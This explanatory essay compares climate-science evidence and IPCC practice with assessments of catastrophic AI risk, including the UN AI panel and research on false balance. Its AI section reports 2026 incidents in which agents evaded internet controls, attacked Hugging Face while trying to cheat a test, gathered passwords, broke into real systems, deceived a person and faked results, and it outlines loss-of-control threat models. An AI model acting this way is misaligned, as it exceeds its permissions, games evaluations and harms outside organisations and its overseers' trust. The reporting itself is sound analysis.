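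### Why climate scientists agree

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down, so adding more of these gases warms the surface. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the size of the effect in 1896, long before anyone could detect it.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 40 global datasets to measure greenhouse gases and warming. In 2025 the air contained about 426 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly 16 more than in 2019. Between 2016 and 2025 the earth's surface was on average 1.26°C warmer than in the second half of the nineteenth century. Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24°C of this warming to human activity, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. The planet also absorbs more energy than it gives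 off, and the gap has more than doubled since 1976–1995.

Warming alone wouldn't prove that people were responsible, since a brighter sun would also heat the planet. But a brighter sun would warm the stratosphere too, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, while extra carbon dioxide holds heat near the ground and helps the stratosphere lose heat to space. Weather balloons and satellites show the stratosphere cooling as the surface warms. Some of that cooling comes from the loss of ozone, which people also caused.

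Researchers call such a pattern a fingerprint. *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, a 2023 study led by the climate scientist Benjamin Santer, added satellite measurements from 25 to 50 km up, which made the human signal five times clearer against natural variation. According to UCLA's *Stratospheric cooling*, the changes in the stratosphere were 12 to 15 times larger than natural causes could produce.

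### Checking Hansen's forecast

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched within the margin of error, four predicted too much warming and three too little. The earliest forecasters predicted warming in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so they weren't just extending a trend.

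Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming with forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. As in the study of Exxon's projections, this kept a wrong guess about emissions from counting against a model.

James Hansen's 1988 forecast shows why this matters. He and his co-authors had described three possible futures and considered the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54 percent, but it had also assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did. Setting the observed values at 100 makes the comparison easier to follow:

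| | Observed | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, 1988–2017 | 100 | 154 |
| Growth in forcing | 100 | 127 |
| Warming divided by forcing | 1.00 | 1.21 |

Hansen's model warmed about 21 percent too much for a given amount of forcing, which is within the margin of error. Part of that gap arises because the models give air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea, which makes the models' trends look about 7 percent too high. After Hausfather and colleagues accounted for forcing, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

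The correction isn't perfect. Scientists don't know the true forcing exactly, mainly because the effect of airborne particles is hard to measure. RealClimate (2019) adds that the method works badly when forcing doesn't rise steadily, as in Hansen's lowest scenario, which fails the corrected test. One of the four researchers also works at Hansen's old institute, though the team published its data and code so that others could repeat the check.

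The method can also expose lucky forecasts. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 out of 1 on temperature, but only 0.41 on warming for a given amount of forcing. Two errors had nearly cancelled out in the temperature forecast. Mitchell ignored the time oceans take to warm up, which made the predicted warming too large, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too small.

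### What tests and incidents show about AI

Much of the evidence on AI comes from laboratory tests, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which researchers give a model a reason to disobey or deceive and count how often it does. These tests show what a model can do under pressure, but because the researchers choose the pressure, they don't show how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

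In the summer of 2026, several tests affected people and organisations outside the laboratory. In one, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause of the attack was that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so many continued for days. At least one noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and still considered going ahead.

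*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on, so the models mostly took real targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The oldest of the three models continued after realising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

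AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a similar problem on 28 July. It had run one cybersecurity test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that an agent behaved in a potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being told to. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the models' safety filters.

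Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten to about one in twelve. The tests and conditions were different, so the gap doesn't mean that one group's models were thousands of times more dangerous. Nobody can yet give a general rate at which AI agents misbehave. But the incidents aren't isolated. The research group METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

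News reports sometimes went further than the evidence. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, was accurate, but the story began by calling OpenAI's models "rogue", which suggests machines with plans of their own. The description is defensible for OpenAI's agents, which strayed far from their assigned tasks, but would be misleading for most of Anthropic's, which were attempting their assigned exercise.

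Researchers also measure what AI can do, and METR's estimate of the longest coding task it can complete doubled more than ten times between 2022 and early 2026. This is strong evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't measure danger directly. Climate scientists can use physics to estimate roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody has a formula that connects the length of a coding task to the chance of losing control of AI.

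The remaining evidence is theoretical. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with different goals would use some of the same means, and the Hugging Face incident gives it some support. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The theory predicts this sort of behaviour, but not how often it should happen or in which systems, so nobody can score it the way Hausfather and colleagues scored Hansen's forecast.

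### From present evidence to catastrophe

An argument that AI will escape human control usually has several steps, and researchers have measured only the early ones.

| Step | Main evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do long technical tasks, including breaking into computers | Capability tests and the incidents of 2026 | Measured |
| Current models sometimes disobey or deceive | Laboratory tests and the same incidents | Measured, but the rate depends on the test |
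| More capable models will still do this, and developers will fail to prevent it | Comparisons between a few models, and theory | Inferred |
| Such a system could gain lasting power over the people trying to stop it | Mostly theory | Inferred |
| This would lead to mass death or a permanent loss of human control | Theory | Inferred |

Differences of judgement about each inferred step compound into much larger differences in the total. Suppose someone gives each of the last three steps a probability of 90 percent, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Someone who gives each step 50 percent gets 12.5 percent, and someone who gives each 10 percent gets 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how experts who accept every reported incident can still disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

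The evidence on whether better models will behave better is mixed. Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped when it identified its target as real. But at OpenAI, complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls if safeguards are inadequate. The incident clearly supports that claim. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the outside investigators, suggests that it might also be the last warning people get. This is a forecast, and the investigator described the post as a personal view.

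The case for misuse risk requires fewer assumptions about how AI will behave, because some people already want to cause mass harm. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. It is still an inference that attackers could use these models to kill millions of people before anyone stopped them.

### The unsettled part of climate science

Climate scientists also have to make forecasts that go beyond their measurements. They know that people are warming the planet, but still disagree about how severe some effects will be and how close the world is to certain tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly or can't easily recover. One example is the collapse of the Atlantic currents, which the IPCC considered a less remote possibility in 2021 than in 2013.

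The success of past climate models doesn't settle these questions. Hausfather and colleagues tested only predictions of average surface temperature, and a model can get that right but be wrong about an ocean current or an ice sheet. Forecasts for 2100 also depend on decisions about emissions that people haven't yet made. Over less than thirty years, forcing in Hansen's highest scenario grew 97 percent faster than actual forcing.

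Warming can also cause more warming. Forster and colleagues cite research that found wetlands released 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in the 2010s than in the 2000s, mostly because of rising temperatures. This increase equals only about 2 percent of human methane emissions, but scientists have to estimate how quickly it will grow.

Late-century climate risk is therefore a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk than the cause of present warming is. Scientists who warn that the Atlantic currents could collapse and researchers who warn that AI could escape human control both start from measured changes and predict an event that no one has directly observed. The climate prediction has better support, because the physics of moving water is well understood and ocean sediments contain traces of past changes in the currents. AI researchers have no comparable theory and no past loss of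 control to study.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Most reporters can't check a climate model or an argument about superintelligence, so they have to decide how much to trust the experts' agreement. Experts can agree for reasons other than knowledge. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, describes a 1956 report on radiation in which leading American geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

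Miller argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and proposes three conditions:

- **Shared standards.** The experts use the same basic concepts and agree on what counts as evidence.
- **Varied evidence.** Different kinds of evidence all appear to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

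He illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that secondhand smoke doesn't cause lung cancer. Studies of patients and of the chemistry of smoke all support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund every study. Although the evidence is varied, the funding is a better explanation for the agreement than knowledge is.

A consensus can exist despite a few dissenters. If each of 100 scientists has a 95 percent chance of accepting a view, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 percent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 percent. Miller's conditions are also matters of degree. If a consensus fails them, the agreement gives outsiders no extra reason to believe the view, though the view may still be true.

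The consensus on the cause of warming meets these conditions well. Climate scientists share the same physics and test their projections against temperature records kept by several separate groups. The evidence comes from thermometers, balloons, satellites and models. Even Exxon's scientists, whose employer stood to lose from the finding, reached much the same result. Science has long underrepresented women and people from developing countries, which Miller would still count as a weakness.

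The evidence that current AI models sometimes misbehave is also fairly strong. It comes from two rival companies, a government institute and outside researchers, all of whom can recognise an unauthorised break-in. Its main weakness is that outsiders depend on the companies for access. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data.

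Agreement that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, or that it won't, would be harder to trust. Some experts see strong evidence in an argument about the goals a capable machine would have, while others want a record of similar events. Much of the evidence for the later steps is theory, and many of the people who study the danger share funders or work for the companies building AI. Surveys can't solve these problems. Miller accepts the sociologist Steve Fuller's point that people who give a pollster the same answer may have understood the question differently and have unrelated reasons. Even if a survey found that 95 percent of AI researchers expected a catastrophe, a reporter would still have to ask what persuaded them.

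### Why a missing track record is no comfort

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made a more cautious claim when the panel published its preliminary report. He pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour and said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (UN, 2026). A headline would misrepresent him if it said that scientists expect a catastrophe, or suggested that there is nothing to worry about until one has happened.

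The lack of past disasters is reassuring only if a real danger would probably have caused one by now. A driver who has gone thirty years without an accident is probably careful, because a reckless driver would have crashed. But AI capable of taking control from humanity would be new, so optimists and pessimists would both expect no takeover so far. The absence of one is therefore no reason to change an estimate of the risk, whether that estimate was 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Human extinction is an extreme case, because no one would survive to record it.

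Smaller failures can still provide some evidence, including about how well people respond. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI's agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and a security alert on 19 July led the company to uncover their activity.

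## What the IPCC does and how the AI panels compare

Reporters covering climate change can rely on the IPCC to weigh the research and publish conclusions that anyone can quote. AI now has two assessment bodies, but they work somewhat differently from the IPCC, in ways that affect how far newsrooms can rely on them.

### How scientists and governments write an IPCC report

The IPCC's members are governments. Experts first draft an outline of a report, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains, and governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them, seeking a range of disciplines and regions and a mix of people with and without IPCC experience.

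Outside experts volunteer to review the authors' first draft. Experts and governments then review the second draft, along with a first version of the short Summary for Policymakers. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors deal with the comments. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), they also check that the chapter reflects genuine differences of view in the literature. The IPCC eventually publishes every comment with the authors' reply, so a scientist who feels ignored can point to the record.

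The IPCC's fifth assessment, finished in 2014, took six years and more than 830 lead authors and review editors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. About 2,000 expert reviewers sent in over 140,000 comments.

Finally, government delegates go through the summary line by line and have to agree on every sentence. The authors are in the room to stop them from agreeing on anything that the chapters don't support. These sessions last about a week and often run through the night towards the end, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The full report, which can be thousands of pages long, gets a lighter form of endorsement called acceptance, in which governments recognise it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating its wording, according to another IPCC factsheet (2024). Reporters mostly quote the summary, which is the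 part governments help to word.

### "Very likely" and "high confidence"

IPCC authors use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which words such as "likely" stand for stated ranges of probability or levels of confidence. The rules are in a four-page document by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. One scale covers probability:

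| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale covers confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, not its probability, and authors can use it where they have no numbers.

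Several of the IPCC's rules would be useful to anyone writing about AI. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and agreement, for instance as "limited evidence, low agreement", without assigning a confidence level. They mustn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. If one finding depends on another, they should judge each separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before the discussion starts.

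Calibrated language gave reporters wording they could quote and compare across reports. When the IPCC moved from "likely" in 2001 to "very likely" in 2007, reporters could treat the change as news and say exactly how much firmer the finding had become. Quoting the IPCC's wording also protected them from the charge that they had chosen a strong word themselves.

### What readers think the words mean

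Most people don't read the terms as the IPCC intends. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could consult the IPCC's table of terms at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each term, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)".

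| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Access to the IPCC's table of probability ranges helped only a little, perhaps because people don't stop to look things up. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself still left 41 percent of estimates outside those ranges, down from 53 percent.

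Later research found the same problem elsewhere. Fordham University describes a study of over 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries, most of whom put "very likely" at around 70 percent. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the average in Budescu's research was 62 percent and said the IPCC was unintentionally sowing doubt.

People read every calibrated term as closer to 50 percent than intended, so they underestimate "very likely" outcomes and overestimate "very unlikely" ones. If an AI panel wrote that human extinction was "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 10 percent, a typical reader might take the chance to be as high as one in three. The exact figure might not apply to AI, because the experiment used sentences about climate and people may read the same words differently when the stakes are higher. But an editor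 who quotes a calibrated term should print the number beside it.

### Delay and bargaining

The IPCC is slow. A six-year assessment of AI that finished today would have begun about two years before ChatGPT came out.

The IPCC is also stuck on when to publish its next set of reports. Carbon Brief reported in October 2026 that countries had failed to agree on the timing for the sixth time running. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended that month's meeting in Addis Ababa without a deal. Varadhan (2026) reports in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that governments may have to plan their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed.

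The dispute is about politics as well as workload. Some governments want all three main reports in 2028 to inform the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Others object to rushing the science to fit a political calendar, since the authors were chosen only in August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under consideration. Each would deliver the report on physical science in April or May 2028 and the other two between July 2028 and July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the fastest timetable would deliver only one of the three reports in time. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but still had no timetable, as Basu (2026) reported in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

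Governments bargain over the wording too. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter based partly on observation of IPCC meetings, finds that some arguments over the summary are real disagreements about how to interpret the science. Others are diplomatic and arise when a sentence touches on something that countries are negotiating elsewhere. The timetable dispute shows that governments can also weaken an assessment by delaying it.

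### Two assessments of AI

The older AI assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, but the writers had the final say on the text. The report covers only general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and concentrates on its risks. The writers say that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and don't offer a probability of their own.

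The UN AI panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a broader remit. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and writes a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any. Governments don't have to approve the text. The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

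More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 appointed come from 37 countries. Four are from the United States and China, which together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters.

The panel's rules exclude military AI, and its members interpret this as also excluding military chemical and biological threats. So if their work doesn't mention AI in nuclear command systems, that doesn't mean they looked and found no danger.

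| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Bureau, from lists drawn up by governments and others | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair's team |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The 40 members | The writers |
| Scope | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |
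| How readers learn of disagreement | Confidence levels and published review comments | A general disclaimer, and ranges for some forecasts | Descriptions of where experts differ |
| Probabilities | Yes, on a fixed scale | None for catastrophe | None for catastrophe |
| Pace | About six years for the fifth assessment | Months for the first report, then yearly | About a year between full editions |

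The two AI assessments are less independent than they look. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel as well, and its members cite the International AI Safety Report for several of their main points. A reporter who wrote that two international bodies had separately reached the same conclusion would be counting some of the evidence twice.

### What the UN panel concluded

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. At the launch, the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but no outside review like the IPCC's. Wider consultation was to follow, and UN officials expect the first full report in 2027.

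The haste shows in places. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the body of the report uses 1940. More seriously, the panel cites a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others to support its statement that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI. The statement may well be right, but an eleven-year-old theoretical paper can't show what methods exist in 2026. IPCC authors have to explain in the text how they weighed the evidence for each key finding, and following that rule would probably have exposed the problem.

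The panel's central idea is the "evidence dilemma", a term also used in the International AI Safety Report. Governments need evidence before they make big decisions about AI, but by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. Newsrooms face a similar problem, because a reporter who waits for an assessment will be late. The figures in the panel's assessment run only to May 2026, so it does not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July.

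The members openly acknowledge much of what they don't know. They can't say whether AI's gains on particular tasks will lead to economy-wide growth, or how AI will affect employment. They find that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the size of this danger is "poorly understood". They also have little evidence on whether existing rules for AI work.

They handle disagreement about the economy especially well. They set out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 percent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output with a collapse in wages, and explain the assumptions behind each. They don't do the same for loss of control. They write that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, but don't mention that some researchers think the whole scenario implausible. Their list of evidence gaps also leaves out loss of control,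 though the list only gives examples.

The sentence most likely to make news is in the summary, where the members write that the gap between AI's fast-improving abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They don't define "catastrophic". Their first examples are malicious uses of AI by novices, including fraud and financial manipulation as well as biotechnology. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in their findings. A reader can't tell how bad an outcome they mean, and "may" could stand for almost any probability. Budescu and colleagues had warned about this combination, and advised the IPCC to define an event precisely before attaching a probability to it, because otherwise people who disagree about a sentence may be disagreeing about either the event or its probability.

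The panel was right not to invent a probability. Under the IPCC's rules, a forecast that depends on poorly understood processes doesn't get even a confidence level. But the members could have graded their claims with the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement. "Current AI models sometimes break their instructions" might be rated as having robust evidence and high agreement, while "AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe" might be rated as having limited evidence and low agreement. These ratings are only illustrations, but with ratings like them a reporter could tell which claim to state as a finding and which to present as a dispute. Readers could also see next year whether the evidence had grown stronger, which they can't do when the panel says only "may".

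### Speeches that went further than the findings

When Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the report, he told governments, "Do not wait," and added that "we can no longer say we did not know", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). As a politician, Guterres is entitled to draw a political lesson, but a reporter would be mistaken to present his words as the scientists' conclusion, because the panel had just listed many things that nobody knows.

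Ressa went further than the text too. In the press release she called the risks to "our species" too high, which is a judgement about how much risk people should accept. At the launch she described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The report's own disclaimer refers only to "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. If some members wanted stronger warnings and others wanted milder ones, a compromise would fall somewhere in between, and the milder group wouldn't call it a floor.

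Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree about AI because they expect different levels of capability. But the panel cites a large forecasting exercise in which most of the disagreement remained even when forecasters assumed the same rate of progress, because they differed over how labour markets would respond. These slips are minor, but people answering questions live are less precise than people drafting a report, so reporters should quote the report for its findings and the chairs for their opinions.

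The members also strayed from their promise not to prescribe policy. They call AI agents "a step change that demands action", and say that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of online systems instead of individual posts. Many readers will agree, but critics who don't now have a reason to dismiss the rest as advocacy.

### Should governments approve the text?

An AFP reporter made the opposite complaint to the chairs. She said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also confined itself to explaining the science, that this "didn't work", and that a panel unable to make recommendations might fail in the same way. Bengio replied that the UN had deliberately given the politics to a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences, and gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who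 had seen that process had advised the panel to avoid it.

He has a good case, because approval takes time and AI changes within months. Governments whose companies build the technology would have the most to lose from an unwelcome sentence, and under the IPCC's rules any of them could hold out against it. A summary that the US and Chinese governments both had to approve might include very little about either country's companies.

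Approval has a large advantage, though, because a government that has agreed to a sentence can't easily call it the work of activists later. This is much of why editors could treat the IPCC as a referee. When a politician disputed the human cause of warming, a reporter could point out that the politician's own government had accepted it. The UN AI panel's findings carry the considerable authority of 40 experts, but any government can dismiss them.

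The IPCC's lighter procedure suggests a compromise in which governments could formally accept an AI report as a fair account of the evidence but couldn't change its wording. They would share some responsibility for the report, and if they refused to accept it, they would have to do so publicly. The General Assembly already has some power over the panel because it can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in a review during its 2027–28 session.

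Alternatively, a research conference could establish what the field agrees on without involving governments. Researchers could vote on precisely worded statements and publish the number for and against each. That would be quick, and it would give reporters a count of opinion, which neither AI assessment provides. But a vote would share the weaknesses of the existing surveys, so it could supplement an assessment but not replace one.

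The UN now has a body of scientists on AI, which is what some people mean by an "IPCC for AI". The term can also mean a body whose conclusions governments have signed, and no AI body like that exists.

### From the report to the headlines

Four headlines from the days around the launch treated the panel's sentence about catastrophe quite differently, which makes them a small test of whether writers keep an assessment's hedges. They come from the research blog beSpacific (2026); UN News, *‘The science is here’*; the news agency IPS, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026); and the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026).

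| Outlet | Subject of the headline | What happened to "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" |
|---|---|---|
| beSpacific | "Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks" | Kept, with "may" |
| UN News | Guterres welcomes the assessment | Left out, though a subheading asks "Better world or catastrophic harm?" |
| IPS | The launch and the coming conference | Left out |
| Media Rights Agenda | AI's benefits depend on governance, investment and cooperation | Left out |

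None of the headlines turned "may" into "will". The beSpacific headline is, if anything, more cautious than the report, because a risk is already only a possibility and "may pose a risk" hedges it further. It also begins with "unchecked", which the panel used in a different sentence, about the "considerable" risks of deploying AI too fast. The other three headlines left out the warning.

Four headlines are far too few to judge the press by, and none comes from a large newspaper, while one comes from the UN itself. They do fit Ressa's remark at the launch that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder ones. But some of these writers reasonably left out the warning. Most of the report is about other things, such as unequal access to AI and harm to children, and a headline about catastrophe would have misrepresented it in another way.

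The clearest example of a lost hedge is in the UN's own news story. The panel had written that if the recent rate of improvement continued, AI agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. UN News listed this among the panel's warnings but left out the condition. A reporter who relied on that list instead of the report would have repeated an unconditional prediction that the panel hadn't made.

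## Whether false balance and consensus messages change what people believe

Editors stopped pairing climate scientists with sceptics partly because they thought the practice misled people. Psychologists have tested this belief and found good support for it. People who read an expert on each side of a question tend to think experts are more divided than they are. Telling people about a consensus corrects that impression but does much less to change what they want governments to do.

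### What people take from a two-sided story

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) studied false balance using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles that gave claims for and against the link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

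Those readers drew a sensible conclusion from the information they had, because someone who knows only that two experts disagree can't tell that one of them shares the view of almost the whole profession. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, therefore ran a harder test, in which everyone also saw exactly how many experts were on each side.

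In one of his experiments, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. They were split on the other two, one of which was about the minimum wage: 38 percent agreed that an increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and knew that the comments had been chosen to include one from each side.

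The two comments made participants see much less agreement among economists on the nearly unanimous questions, even though the true percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the divided questions, the comments made little difference.

Koehler found the same pattern with film reviews. Participants estimated the overall scores of ten films from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews, and some also read excerpts from the best and worst review of each. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. Psychologists often express such effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary, and by convention call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 in two versions of the experiment,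 and 0.59 in a third where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it properly. Viewers give a television debate at least as much attention, so its effect could be larger too.

Koehler offers several possible explanations. One is that people don't discount an example enough when they know it is unusual. In an older experiment he cites, people who watched an interview with a prison guard generalised from him to other guards, despite knowing that he was exceptionally cruel. News audiences may generalise from a lone dissenter in the same way.

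His experiments measured what people thought experts believed, and few participants probably had strong feelings about taxi fares or unnamed films. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change itself. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of how far experts agreed, even when a consensus view accompanied it. This happened whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. The BBC's requirement that journalists say whether a guest has scientific authority may therefore protect audiences less than the BBC hoped.

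### How much a statement of agreement repairs

After some participants had read the contrarian view, Imundo and Rapp also told them where the weight of evidence lay, which reduced the damage from false balance. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp says that people use reminders of the consensus when they get them.

Koehler's results suggest that people only partly use information about how many experts hold each view. His participants had better information than newspapers normally print, but the two comments still distorted their judgement, whether they saw the percentages before or after the comments. Presentation may help. Koehler describes an experiment on vaccines in which numbers corrected people's own beliefs more when shown with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority.

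This is a problem for Sharon Dunwoody's proposal that reporters quote both sides and then say which has more support. When experts nearly all agree, readers will probably still overestimate the dissent, so an editor has some reason to leave the dissenter out. Quoting both sides is less of a problem when experts really are split. AI researchers divide almost evenly on whether the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent, and Koehler's results for divided questions suggest that quoting one researcher from each side would mislead few people about that. Doing the same on whether current AI models ever disobey instructions would mislead many more.

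### The gateway belief model

A consensus message is a short statement telling people what share of experts agree on a finding. The usual one says that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that people are causing global warming, a figure that comes from counts of papers and surveys of specialists. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that such a message works through a chain of changes:

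1. People raise their estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. They become more convinced that the climate is changing and that people are the cause.
3. They worry more.
4. They give more support to public action.

In the "gateway belief" model, changing how much people think scientists agree leads to changes in their other views on climate change. Frank Luntz had assumed much the same in a memo, later quoted by van der Linden and colleagues, that advised Republicans to keep scientific uncertainty at the centre of the debate.

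They tested the chain on 1,104 Americans, who answered questions about climate change on scales from 0 to 100, saw either a consensus message or something unrelated, and answered again. At the start, people thought on average that 67 percent of scientists agreed. The message raised the average estimate by 12.8 points compared with the control group.

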